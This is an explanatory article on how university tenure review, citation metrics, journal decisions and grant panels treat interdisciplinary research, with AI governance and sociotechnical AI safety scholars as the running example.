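# How tenure review treats interdisciplinary scholars of AI governance and sociotechnical AI safety

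## How tenure review works and why AI governance research crosses departments

The American Association of University Professors, in *The 2022 AAUP Survey of Tenure Practices*, defines tenure as an indefinite academic appointment that a university can terminate only for cause or under extraordinary circumstances such as a financial emergency. About 87 percent of four-year institutions in the United States have a tenure system. Assistant professors at these institutions serve a probationary period, 5.7 years on average, and the university then decides, usually in the sixth year, whether they receive tenure or must leave.

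Scholars of AI governance and sociotechnical AI safety come up for tenure with work that draws on computer science, philosophy, law and public policy, but the first people to vote on their cases normally belong to one department. A common worry is that they therefore do worse than equally good colleagues who stay inside a single field. Following a case from start to finish helps show where that could happen.

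### The steps of a tenure case

Procedures differ between universities, but Penn State's *Administrative Guidelines for AC23 Promotion and Tenure Procedures and Regulations* describes a fairly typical sequence. The department that hires an assistant professor becomes the tenure home, the unit that holds the professor's tenure and normally runs the review. Appointments in two units complicate this process. In the second and fourth years, a department committee, the department head and the dean of the college each assess the candidate's progress. The dean then sends the candidate a written evaluation, and a poor one can end the appointment before the sixth year. The early evaluations stay on file in full, so if a committee writes in year two that a candidate publishes in too many directions, everyone who votes in year six can read that criticism.

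The candidate and the department head assemble the dossier for the final review. It contains the department's written criteria, records of teaching, research and service, and a narrative statement of at most 2,000 words in which the candidate explains how their work fits their larger goals. For a candidate with papers in a machine learning venue, a law review and a philosophy journal, the statement is the main chance to argue that the papers form one research programme.

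The dean collects at least four external letters, which are confidential assessments of the candidate's research by scholars at other universities. The letter writers must outrank the candidate. Candidates may suggest names but may not contact the writers, and deans should avoid the candidate's former teachers, students and close collaborators. At Penn State, the dean asks for a critical evaluation of the candidate's achievements and reputation "within their discipline", a phrase that refers to only one field.

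A department committee of at least three tenured professors votes first, and a tie counts as a no. The department head writes a separate judgment. The dossier then goes to a college committee, the dean, a university-wide committee, the provost (the chief academic officer) and the president, who decides. Candidates who fail lose their jobs at the end of the seventh year. Penn State's engineering college includes the same sixth-year review in its 2026–2027 calendar.

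*Internal Promotion to Tenured Professor from a Tenure-Track Position* describes a more extensive review at Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS). The department needs at least ten letters from people without close ties to the candidate, and it asks each writer to compare the candidate with four or five named scholars. If the work spans several fields, the department may write to scholars in all of them, and Harvard then expects more than ten letters. Every writer still gets the same comparison list but may substitute other names. After the department votes, a faculty-wide committee advises the dean. The last stage is usually an ad hoc committee made up of the president or provost and professors from other universities and other Harvard departments.

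### Where the judges are specialists

The letter writers come closest to being specialists in the candidate's own topic. Members of the department committee specialize in the discipline but not always in the topic, and hardly anyone above the department specializes in either. Florida State University's *2026/2027 Promotion and Tenure Memo* provides for a university committee with at least one elected member from each college, so most of its members work in fields far from any given candidate's. The University of Memphis *Faculty Handbook* describes the provost's review as taking "an even broader perspective", and the provost there also weighs matters unrelated to the candidate, such as how many professors the department already has at each rank.

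Penn State explicitly makes the department responsible for placing the work in "a disciplinary perspective". Later levels "rely on this analysis" while they check the case against the college's or university's criteria and look at equity between units and procedural fairness. Reviewers at these levels don't normally read the research. The university leaves sample publications out of the dossier, and later reviewers receive the articles only if they ask for them.

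*Review of External Promotion & Tenure Review Letters*, by Cervato, Bilen-Green and colleagues, explains that external letters are partly for college and university committees and senior administrators, who may lack the knowledge or time to evaluate a candidate's research. All 146 universities in the top US research category ask for the letters, but only 23 of the 133 in the next category require at least one.

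This design is sensible for a candidate inside one discipline, because people who know the field judge the work and people outside it check that the judging was fair. It is less reliable for a scholar between fields. A computer science committee may be able to assess only half of a colleague's work on AI liability, yet every later level relies on what that committee writes. The National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) noted that interdisciplinary work usually falls outside the expertise of the department members who evaluate it, and that reviewers who understand all of it are hard to find.

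Departments also have more power to stop a case than to get it approved. In the University of South Carolina's *Tenure and Promotion Flowchart*, a negative vote in the unit ends the process unless the candidate appeals. A Harvard department can drop a case before requesting any external letters. But a favourable vote is only advice, as under the University at Buffalo's *Policies, Procedures, and Criteria for Faculty Personnel Actions (Beginning July 1, 2025)*, where recommendations at all levels are advisory to the president.

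At Harvard, a department's support is sometimes not enough to win tenure, so any penalty for interdisciplinary scholars may also arise later in the review. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Discuss Tenure Denials*, departments accounted for 61 percent of tenure denials between 2013–14 and 2017–18, 44 percent in the next five years and 30 percent in the two years after that. The ad hoc stage accounted for 26, 50 and 40 percent over the same periods. In the latest period, Harvard turned down ten of 35 candidates, three of them in departments and four at the ad hoc stage. Harvard's dean for faculty affairs warned against drawing a trend from such small numbers.

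### Why the research doesn't fit in one department

Interdisciplinary research combines the knowledge, methods or questions of two or more disciplines. One clear example is AI governance, the study of the laws, institutions, standards and policies that steer how people build and use AI. Sociotechnical AI safety treats AI harms as products of AI systems together with the people and institutions around them.

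Self-driving car crashes illustrate that second definition. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, Oduro and Kneese recount official investigations of two crashes during public testing. Both cars had appropriate technical safety features, but the human operators rarely used them, or used them hesitantly, so an engineer who examined only the car would have missed the cause. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on the study of industrial disasters to argue that individuals make bad decisions all the time, and that these lead to accidents only when the structure of the surrounding system allows it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, which is mostly about the model and too little about the setting.

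Several disciplines bear on who should be liable for the acts of an AI agent, a program that carries out a chain of actions without a person approving each one. Suppose a company lets an agent handle its purchasing and the agent agrees to a ruinous contract. A computer scientist would ask whether the developer could have predicted this and whether anyone can tell from the logs which instruction led to it. A philosopher would ask whether the agent itself acted in the sense that matters for blame, or whether responsibility always lies with some person. A lawyer would ask which existing doctrine fits, perhaps product liability or the rules for employees who act on an employer's behalf. A legislature that wants a new rule would need to know how developers and insurers would respond to it. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) counts accountability and governance among the challenges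 that such systems raise. In an article on the whole problem, a sound legal argument could depend on a claim about logs that a law faculty would be unable to check.

Fairness in automated decisions is an older example of a problem that needs several disciplines. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes individual fairness, the similar treatment of similar people, from group fairness, which requires equal acceptance rates or equal error rates across groups. Equal acceptance rates and equal error rates can conflict. Suppose 50 percent of loan applicants in one group would repay, and 80 percent in another. A model approves a share *t* of the people who would repay and a share *f* of those who wouldn't, and equal error rates mean that *t* and *f* are the same in both groups. The approval rates are then 0.5*t* + 0.5*f* for the first group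 and 0.8*t* + 0.2*f* for the second. They match only if *t* = *f*, but then the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often and is useless. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality to give up. That choice is a moral judgment, anti-discrimination law limits the options, and a regulator must turn the result into a rule that banks can follow.

Some sociotechnical research is different. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of research on making AI systems conform to human values, identifies 32 papers that treat this as a problem of safety constraints. The social part of these papers is usually a set of policy standards turned into harmful prompts and scoring rubrics, often taken from existing datasets with no systematic check of whether they suit the people concerned. A computer science department can probably evaluate such a paper as it would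 any other, so crossing fields poses little risk to its author.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, including governance proposals and philosophical work on whether AI systems are agents. In practice, they find, researchers often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They add that how a discipline is defined affects how its members set norms for evaluating research and whom outsiders accept as experts. A dean looking for "AI safety" experts to write letters for a tenure case will draw up a very different list under the broad definition than under the narrow one.

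### Three claims about a penalty

An "interdisciplinary penalty" may mean that interdisciplinary papers attract fewer citations than comparable disciplinary ones, that reviewers find them harder to evaluate, or that their authors fare worse in tenure review. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false. A paper on algorithmic fairness can collect many citations from lawyers and sociologists and still puzzle the computer scientists who vote on its author's tenure. Reviewers who are unsure how to judge the work might be harsh, or they might give the candidate the benefit of the doubt.

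Scholars can also be denied tenure for reasons unrelated to how reviewers read their work. The National Academies reported that many departments expect "double duty", meaning interdisciplinary research on top of a full disciplinary output. A department may value the interdisciplinary research but still not accept it as a substitute for disciplinary work. Fields also differ in their authorship customs and where they publish, which makes output hard to compare. If interdisciplinary scholars get tenure less often, part of the reason could be that they finish fewer papers that the department counts. The National Academies committee drew on interviews, workshops, surveys and its members' own experience, and described much of this material as anecdotal.

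Tenure files are confidential, which makes it hard to test for an interdisciplinary penalty by matching several hundred interdisciplinary and disciplinary candidates with similar output and comparing the votes. Penn State wants the confidentiality of the process respected "forever" and withholds the external letters even from the candidate. Temple University's *Presidential Guidelines for the Review of Tenure and Promotion* treat the files as personnel records, open only to those with a part in the review or an appeal, and candidates never learn who their evaluators were. Harvard keeps even the timing of the president's deliberations secret. A few researchers have gained access. Cervato and colleagues cite one study of more than 2,000 promotion and tenure cases at ten institutions and another of more than 1,400 external letters, but as evidence of bias, particularly against women and faculty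 of colour, and not as tests of an interdisciplinary penalty.

The evidence for the claim about tenure is therefore indirect. Citation studies can show whether papers that mix fields get less attention, but not whether a tenure committee cared. They commonly measure the mixing from a paper's references, for instance with the Rao-Stirling index, a score from 0 to 1. Journal and grant decisions are closer to tenure review because experts accept or reject real work, but those experts judge one manuscript or proposal rather than a person's whole record. Career records follow individuals and can show who found a post, got promoted or left the university, but seldom why. An AI researcher who leaves for a company in the fourth year looks the same in the data whether the reason was an attractive offer or a bad mid-term review, and a tenure rate that covers only people who reached the sixth year omits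 both cases.

Interviews and surveys can help explain tenure decisions, but candidates who never saw their letters are partly guessing, and committee members have promised confidentiality. Written standards and the rules for joint appointments are public far more often than tenure files, but they describe how a committee should treat an interdisciplinary candidate, which may differ from how it did. Studies of external letters use the text that committees read, but only from universities willing to open their files.

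## Citation studies of interdisciplinary research

Of the three claims about a penalty, the claim that interdisciplinary papers are undercited is the easiest to test, because databases record the citations between millions of papers. It is wrong as a general statement, since ten years or more after publication, papers that draw on several fields have usually collected at least as many citations as comparable papers that stay in one. Many of them are undercited in the first few years, and this seems to last longer when a paper divides its references evenly between fields. Studies contradict each other on papers that combine very distant fields.

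### The Rao-Stirling index

Measures based on references rest on the assumption that a paper which cites both lawyers and computer scientists also draws on both fields. The Rao-Stirling index is the sum

Σ *dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ*

over all pairs of different fields. Here *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the shares of the references that belong to fields *i* and *j*, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between the two fields, from 0 to 1. Researchers usually calculate the distances from citation data, so two fields are close if, for example, the same papers often cite both.

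Suppose an article on AI liability takes 50 percent of its references from computer science, 30 percent from law and 20 percent from philosophy. The distances between fields, invented for this example, are 0.8 between computer science and law, 0.7 between computer science and philosophy, and 0.6 between law and philosophy. Computer science and law contribute 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.120, computer science and philosophy 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.070, and law and philosophy 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. These add up to 0.226, and the formula counts every pair in both orders, so the article scores 0.452. A paper with 90 percent of its references in computer science and 10 percent in law scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.144.

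A score can rise because a paper cites more fields (variety), spreads its references more evenly among them (balance) or cites fields that are further apart (disparity), and the score alone doesn't show which. A paper split evenly between computer science and a neighbouring field at distance 0.2 scores 0.1, lower than the score of the paper that takes only a tenth of its references from law.

The index also counts a passing mention the same as a borrowed method. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) graded about 35,000 citations on a five-level scale of how deeply the citing article engaged with the cited work. About 64 percent were at the lowest level and only about 2 percent were in the top two. Authors engaged less deeply with work from other disciplines than with work from their own. A long list of law references in a machine learning paper may therefore be weak evidence of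 how much the paper draws on law.

### Fewer papers, but more citations for each

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied 854 scientists at 52 American university research centres that work with industry. They scored about 32,000 of the scientists' articles for interdisciplinarity, using a version of the Rao-Stirling index, and averaged the scores for each person. In the published version of this draft, which has slightly different estimates, a scientist whose average score was 0.10 higher published 9.6 percent fewer articles over a career but received 6.2 percent more citations (reported in Leahey 2018, *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research*).

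In the draft, a scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity had 24 articles and 297 citations, while one at the 20th percentile had 26 articles and 253 citations. But scientists with fewer articles tended to attract less attention. Including this indirect effect made the overall effect of interdisciplinarity on citations slightly negative, so interdisciplinary scientists may have gained nothing even though their papers did better.

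Most of the drop in output seems to arise before papers are submitted. Scientists who kept the same collaborators had a smaller drop. In a small survey, teams whose papers were more interdisciplinary reported more trouble communicating, although the differences were only borderline statistically significant. Slow refereeing is a less likely cause because review times were unrelated to an article's interdisciplinarity score, but this was checked at only two journals.

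The loss of output depended on the distance between the fields a scientist cited, and it disappeared when the researchers only counted the fields. Scientists who published in several disciplines but kept each paper within one were more productive than others. An AI governance scholar who writes a machine learning paper and a separate law review article might avoid the loss that a colleague would suffer by combining the two in one article. A department would also find the separate papers easier to judge, so a candidate has two reasons to avoid the integration that the field needs.

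Leahey and colleagues found that citation counts vary more for interdisciplinary papers, with more papers highly cited and more hardly cited at all. Comparing each scientist's more and less interdisciplinary papers, they found standard deviations in citations of 30.4 and 24.2, respectively. Berkes and colleagues, however, found that interdisciplinary biomedical papers are less often poorly cited. Wide variation in citations is a bigger problem at tenure than later, because a candidate with eight papers is less likely than a full professor with eighty to have a hit that makes up for the failures.

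It is unclear how much of this applies to assistant professors in AI governance. Both main results held among the youngest fifth of the sample, who were at most 13 years past the PhD. However, 80 percent of the scientists worked in science or engineering, and the rest in mathematics, computer science or the social sciences. The sample was also older and more productive than American scientists in general, and included only scientists who had already published.

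### Citations that arrive late

In *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015) counted the citations that 646,669 journal articles from 2001 received over three years and over thirteen. They compared articles within the same journal and adjusted for the number of authors, pages and references. The table gives their separate estimates of the approximate change in citations associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in variety, balance and disparity.

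| | Over 3 years | Over 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | −1.3% | +1.5% |
| Balance | no clear effect | −2.5% |
| Disparity | −2.4% | +5.8% |

Articles that cited many fields, or distant ones, received fewer citations at first but more in the long run. The effects are small. An article that would otherwise have 50 citations after thirteen years gains about three from an extra standard deviation of disparity. Because the comparison is only between articles in the same journal, it would miss an earlier disadvantage if interdisciplinary authors had to settle for less prominent journals.

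Evenly balanced articles did worse in the long run. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to combine two equal bodies of knowledge into something useful than to add a little of one to a core of the other. They also consider that readers trained in a single discipline may fail to see the value of balanced work. Their data can't separate these explanations. The liability article above, with half its references in computer science, is closer to the balanced type than most machine learning papers that cite some law are.

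In *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) divided journal articles into three equal groups by Rao-Stirling score. They used articles published mostly before 2007 so that they could follow citations for a long time. Average yearly citations peaked three years after publication in the least interdisciplinary group, five years in the middle group and seven years in the most interdisciplinary group.

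Tenure review makes that difference expensive. Suppose two assistant professors start in August 2021 and each publishes a paper in January 2023. One paper is disciplinary and its yearly citations peak in 2026, after three years. The other is interdisciplinary and peaks in 2030, after seven. Say that their citations from 2023 to 2032 run as follows:

| Year | Disciplinary paper | Interdisciplinary paper |
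|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 8 | 4 |
| 2025 | 11 | 7 |
| 2026 | 12 | 9 |
| 2027 | 11 | 11 |
| 2028 | 9 | 13 |
| 2029 | 8 | 14 |
| 2030 | 7 | 15 |
| 2031 | 6 | 14 |
| 2032 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 100 |

Both candidates come up for tenure in their sixth year, 2026–27. External letter writers who look up the papers in the summer of 2026 find that the first had 22 citations by the end of 2025 and the second, the interdisciplinary one, had 12. The interdisciplinary paper does not overtake the other in citations until 2030. If the university denies its author tenure in the spring of 2027, that person has to leave in 2028.

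The example is close to a worst case. Looking at individual papers rather than group averages, Zhang and colleagues found that citations peaked on average at 7.1 years for the least interdisciplinary 5 percent and 8.6 years for the most interdisciplinary 5 percent. After they adjusted for factors such as team size, field, journal and the authors' standing, highly interdisciplinary papers took 8.6 percent longer to peak, or about seven months longer for a paper that would otherwise peak after seven years. These figures exclude the 30 percent of papers that had no citations or no clear peak. The delay also varied widely by field, from 2.7 percent in medicine to 29.2 percent in biology before the adjustments. Candidates also publish many of their papers in the fourth and fifth years, so even papers that are cited quickly have few citations by the time of the review.

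### Papers that combine very distant fields

Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, found that papers citing more distant fields generally received fewer citations. They studied 62,408 papers in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science and physics, and adjusted citation counts for differences between fields. Citations rose with variety (the number of fields a paper cited) but fell with balance (how evenly its references were spread across those fields) and disparity (how far apart the fields were), so the overall Rao-Stirling score had no relation to citations. The most successful papers cited several fields close to their own and took only a little from each. A small amount of distance was associated with more citations, but most papers were already past the point where greater distance was associated with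 fewer.

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues suggest two explanations for this. Research that combines distant fields may be riskier and fail more often, or readers may be reluctant to cite papers that challenge the way their field works. The difference matters to a tenure committee because low citations are some evidence that the research didn't succeed if the first explanation is right, but mostly reflect its audience if the second is.

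Several other studies find low citation rates for the most interdisciplinary research. Lan, Katrenko and Pan (2015), in *Analyzing Interdisciplinary Research along Multiple Dimensions of Research Impact*, scored 7.5 million publications from 2009 to 2013 by how far apart the journals they cited were. The most interdisciplinary tenth had a lower citation impact than research in general. All of these publications were less than seven years old, so some of the shortfall may have been due to delayed citation. *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and scientific impact* (2009) covered papers from 2000 in all fields of a large citation database. It found low citation rates both for papers that cited almost only their own discipline and for papers that cited almost only other disciplines.

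The same pattern appears in computer science, the closest of these fields to much AI governance research. *Role of Interdisciplinarity in Computer Sciences* (2017) reports that purely disciplinary and extremely interdisciplinary papers were cited less than those in between and were less likely to be among the 5 percent most cited. The paper suggests that very interdisciplinary work often fails to get attention from the fields it could interest.

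Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, found the opposite using 9.2 million papers from 2000 to 2012. They examined pairs of subdisciplines that appear together in reference lists. Papers that cited the closest pairs received on average 1.26 times the expected number of citations, compared with 1.72 times for papers that cited the most distant pairs. When the pairs were divided into ten groups by distance, the median hardly changed across the four most distant groups, so a few very highly cited pairs account for much of the rise in the average across those four.

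The two studies disagree partly because their methods differ. Larivière and colleagues would count a machine learning paper with 59 references to computer science and one to law as containing a distant pair, while an analysis of whole papers would call it almost purely disciplinary. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues point out this difference and add that Larivière and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of authors or for international collaboration. In Yegros-Yegros and colleagues' own data, distance was also associated with slightly more citations until they made such adjustments. They also review an earlier analysis by Uzzi and colleagues, which found that papers were most likely to be highly cited when they combined mostly conventional references with a few unusual ones. This finding fits both results fairly well, but it gives little reason to expect high citations for research that draws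 equally on law and computer science.

### Why the results differ

The choice of interdisciplinarity measure alone can change a study's conclusion about citations. Wang and colleagues applied seven measures to the same set of articles. Long-run citations rose with the number of fields in the reference list and with the Rao-Stirling score, but rose and then fell as the share of references outside the article's own field increased.

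The most recent large study, *Beyond citation-based metrics* (Liu and Rong, 2026), measures interdisciplinarity from text as well as references. Liu and Rong used a language model to turn the abstracts of 121,194 articles from 2015 to 2025 into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then averaged these lists within each of 19 disciplines. An article scored higher the closer its abstract was to the averages of the 18 disciplines other than its own. Each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with about 2.4 percent more citations. When the researchers added two older reference-based indices to the analysis, the relation turned negative, but the result was too weak to rely on (p = 0.085). Text and references also differ in how they relate to journal acceptance. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) found that journals accept manuscripts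 with interdisciplinary references more often and manuscripts with interdisciplinary topics less often.

Liu and Rong also found differences between fields, with a clear positive relation in computer science, of roughly 5 percent per standard deviation, but none in political science or philosophy. Their study did not cover law and included only 357 philosophy articles, so it provides little or no evidence on two of the main fields behind AI governance. The articles in the full sample averaged 370 citations and every one had at least one, so they can hardly represent the ordinary papers in a tenure dossier.

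Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a more convincing design in *Unlocking the Secrets of Interdisciplinary Research*. They started from 1.05 million journal articles published in 2005 and paired interdisciplinary articles with disciplinary ones of similar team size, journal influence and number of references. Over ten years the interdisciplinary articles generally received more citations, but in physics and chemistry the advantage disappeared and disciplinary papers often did better. In fields such as mathematics, where combining disciplines is rare, interdisciplinary papers needed a broader base of references to match the citations of disciplinary ones. In psychology and biology they did well even with short reference lists. The study left out sociology and history for lack of data.

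Similarly, Leahey and colleagues found that the loss of output was smaller in fields that already did a lot of interdisciplinary work. AI governance could benefit from this if the people who read and cite it are used to interdisciplinary work. None of these studies isolates AI governance papers, and several count only journal articles, which leaves out the conference papers that make up much of the machine learning literature.

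Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how long the studies count citations. A three-year count measures interdisciplinary papers when they are furthest behind, while a count over ten or thirteen years includes the period when they catch up. The shorter count is a less accurate guide to a paper's eventual influence, but it is the one available to a tenure committee.

### Comparing a law article with a machine learning paper

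Raw citation counts depend heavily on the citing field, because fields differ in how many references their papers contain and how much of the cited research the database covers. In Yegros-Yegros and colleagues' sample, the median cell biology paper had 40 references and the median electrical engineering paper had 17. Only 3.5 percent of the cell biology papers had no citations, compared with 15.4 percent of the electrical engineering papers. In law, unlike in machine learning, many footnotes cite statutes and court decisions, which add nothing to any scholar's citation count.

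The usual remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year. Suppose, with invented figures, that law articles from 2023 average 6 citations by 2026 and machine learning papers from 2023 average 60. A law article with 12 citations then scores 2.0, while a machine learning paper with 60 scores 1.0. Wang and colleagues describe a study of Dutch physics programmes in which the more interdisciplinary programmes had fewer citations, but the relation was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for field.

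When an article belongs to both fields, it is unclear which field's average its citations should be divided by. The article on AI liability has 20 citations, which is more than three times the average for law but a third of the average for machine learning. A law school reviewing its author for tenure would consider the article a great success, while a computer science department would conclude that few people noticed it.

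Real data show the same asymmetry. Larivière and colleagues found that papers citing both the social sciences and brain research mostly have high citation rates by social science standards, but many do not by the standards of brain research. According to *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and scientific impact*, much of the apparent effect of interdisciplinarity arises because papers that cite a field with high citation rates are more likely to attract citations from it, whatever their quality. A lawyer who moves towards machine learning can therefore seem to gain from crossing fields, while a machine learning researcher who moves towards law seems to lose. The paper recommends comparing only papers that draw on the same mix of fields, but a tenure committee may have trouble finding any for an unusual mix.

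## Journal and grant decisions on interdisciplinary work

Journals and funders keep records of the work they reject, so their decisions are a more direct test of whether experts judge interdisciplinary research more harshly. The penalty is very small at physical-science journals and depends on the kind of journal. It was bigger in a large Australian grant scheme. The reasons for the penalty are much harder to establish.

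### Why published papers cannot show a penalty

Almost every citation study starts from papers that a journal has accepted. Suppose that interdisciplinary and disciplinary manuscripts both range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Journals accept disciplinary manuscripts above 50 but, out of prejudice, accept interdisciplinary ones only above 70. The published disciplinary papers then have an average quality of 75 and the interdisciplinary ones 85. If better papers attract more citations, someone who sees only the published papers will conclude that crossing fields raises citations, when the advantage exists only because journals held interdisciplinary work to a higher standard.

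Xiang and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies of interdisciplinary papers. Five used only published papers, and the other three inferred reviewers' opinions from indirect signs, such as the time a paper spent under review. Leahey and colleagues had looked at working papers to include work that journals might have rejected. These were more interdisciplinary than the same scientists' published articles, as one would expect if journals were rejecting interdisciplinary work. But the 122 working papers that were eventually published were more interdisciplinary than the 115 that had not been (p = 0.054), which is evidence against that explanation.

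### Topics and references at 62 journals

Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy used records from IOP Publishing, a large science publisher, for 62 physical-science journals from 2018 to 2022. They analysed 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, and gave each two scores, both calculated in much the same way as the Rao-Stirling index. Topic interdisciplinarity is based on the title and abstract, which software sorts into 19 broad fields. Knowledge-base interdisciplinarity is based on the fields of the works in the reference list. A manuscript can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a paper whose title and abstract cover both law and machine learning may cite only machine-learning research.

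A manuscript one standard deviation higher in topic interdisciplinarity was 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted, while one that much higher in knowledge-base interdisciplinarity was 0.9 points more likely. Reviewers' recommendations moved in the same directions, by 0.4 and 0.7 points respectively. These estimates treat each score separately, and because manuscripts with broad topics also tend to have broad references, the two effects partly offset each other. When Xiang and colleagues included both scores in one model, the coefficients roughly doubled, to about two points in each direction.

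The penalty for a broad topic also shrank as the references became broader. In the fitted model, it falls to a little over half its usual size when the references are one standard deviation broader than average, and it nearly vanishes at two. This may be because a question that spans fields needs sources from all of them, or because editors send such papers to reviewers in several fields, who each look for their own literature. On either explanation, the riskiest article on AI liability would be one whose abstract covers both law and computer science but whose references come from only one of them.

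The results also differed by type of journal. At the 28 of 62 journals that the publisher lists as interdisciplinary or under several subjects, both kinds of interdisciplinarity were associated with better outcomes. At the 34 single-subject journals, both were associated with lower acceptance, although reviewers there did not penalize broad references. Xiang and colleagues advise people who write for single-subject journals to keep the topic within the discipline but cite widely. The advice to cite widely fits the reviewers' recommendations at those journals better than the journals' final decisions.

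All of these effects are small. The journals accepted 53.5 percent of the manuscripts in the sample, and a drop of 1.2 points would lower that to 52.3 percent. An assistant professor who submits twelve manuscripts with topics one standard deviation broader than average would lose about one-seventh of an acceptance. Even at two standard deviations and with the larger estimate, the loss is about half an acceptance. Most rejected manuscripts can go to another journal, so a rejection usually delays publication by some months.

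The true penalty could be larger, because the sample is missing many rejected manuscripts. The publisher's records did not include references, so the researchers had to find each manuscript in a public database, where a rejected one appears only if another journal published it or its authors posted it online. Rejected manuscripts made up 60.5 percent of all submissions but only 45.1 percent of the sample. If many of the missing manuscripts covered broad topics, the study would understate the penalty.

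The researchers also could not measure the manuscripts' quality. They compared manuscripts within the same journal, year and type, and adjusted for the number of authors and references and the records of the team's most published and most cited members. Those records partly reflect a team's experience, but they are a poor measure of whether a particular manuscript is sound. The journals also publish few papers that combine very distant fields, such as physics and social science, so the results are weak evidence about a paper that combines law and computer science.

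### Grant proposals in Australia and Europe

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analyses all 18,476 proposals, funded and rejected, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme funds basic research in every discipline. Applicants describe each project by choosing from 1,238 field codes and giving each chosen code a percentage. To score how interdisciplinary each proposal was, Bromham and colleagues adapted a measure biologists use for species diversity. A proposal in a single field scores 0, and one split evenly between the most distant fields scores 1.

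The probability of funding fell steadily as the score rose. In their fitted model,

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1.355 + 0.403*x*)),

where *x* is the interdisciplinarity score. A proposal at 0 has a 20.5 percent chance, one at 0.5 has 17.4 percent and one at 1 has 14.7 percent. From one end of the scale to the other, the chance of a grant falls by more than a quarter.

Interdisciplinary proposals had lower success in nearly all fields, whether the field's overall success rate was high or low. If combining fields simply averaged their success rates, researchers in fields that win fewer grants would have gained from crossing over. The result also held when Bromham and colleagues accounted for the type of university. Larger teams did slightly better whatever their mix of fields. Proposals with words such as "interdisciplinary" in the title or summary scored higher on the interdisciplinarity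 measure and also had lower success.

The analysis did not adjust for applicants' publication records. This omission matters because interdisciplinary scientists tend to publish fewer papers, and a funder that counts papers would rate them lower whatever it thought of the proposal.

*Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals* (Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo, 2022) reports a different result from COST, a European programme that funds international research networks. In 5,330 evaluations of 1,928 proposals by 3,050 reviewers, a proposal's interdisciplinarity had a negligible effect on its score. This was true across scientific fields and regardless of the reviewers' expertise, and there was no sign of reviewers protecting their own disciplines.

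The COST programme puts all proposals into one pool instead of dividing them among disciplinary panels. Each proposal lists up to five research areas, and COST looks for reviewers who match them. Seeber explains in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* (2022) that under a panel system, a proposal combining physics and chemistry normally has to go to one panel or the other, where it competes with proposals much closer to that discipline's core.

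Neither study compared proposals with and without panels, so neither shows that panels cause the penalty. The schemes also fund different things. Covering several fields may make a network of researchers in many countries look better but make a three-person project look overstretched. Seeber leaves open whether the result would hold for grants to individuals or small teams, which are closer to what an assistant professor usually applies for.

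### Inside the panels

For *Beyond blind faith*, Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006) conducted 81 interviews about how 12 panels reached decisions in five American fellowship competitions in the humanities and social sciences. Of these, 66 were with panellists and the rest with chairs and programme officers. Panellists liked broad, original proposals but worried that breadth came at the expense of depth. They described bad proposals as "lazy", "flashy" or "fast and loose", with theories borrowed for show. An art historian said that when students take up anthropology, traditional art historians may see a "closet anthropologist", while anthropologists may not take the work seriously because its framework comes from art history.

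Panellists also followed unwritten rules. They judged a proposal by the standards of the applicant's own discipline and deferred to whoever on the panel knew the subject best. One historian wanted to defend a proposal about Russia but gave way when a specialist said that eleven books in Russian had already covered the topic. An anthropologist felt unable to judge any of the philosophy proposals and always followed the experts. Lamont and colleagues call this deference "blind faith" because those who defer can't tell an expert's sound judgment from personal taste.

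Most of the panellists interviewed believed that people are hardest on work they know well, because outsiders don't see its flaws. An English professor gave high marks to exciting proposals in unfamiliar fields, and another panellist then pointed out that the work was unoriginal. But colleagues described two philosophers as very eager to win awards for philosophy, which seldom gets many, and a historian admitted that generosity to other fields was "a luxury I can afford".

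These are panellists' accounts of their own fairness, and all of them thought the panel had picked the most deserving proposals. The competitions had also chosen panellists partly for their appreciation of interdisciplinary work.

For *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) observed grant panels at a wide variety of funders and interviewed their members. Individual panellists tended to assess only part of an interdisciplinary proposal and to prefer research that resembled their own. Both the way funders organized the review and the panel's discussion could reinforce these tendencies.

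Oxley's *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (2025) covers 75 panels and 82 interviews in eight funding competitions. It found that panellists gave more weight to a proposal's faults than to its potential, and that discussion usually made them more negative. Instructions that reserved the top score for faultless proposals made this worse, as did low success rates, which led panellists to see their job as finding reasons to reject. An interdisciplinary proposal gives such a panel more opportunities to find fault, since a specialist in each field can find something missing.

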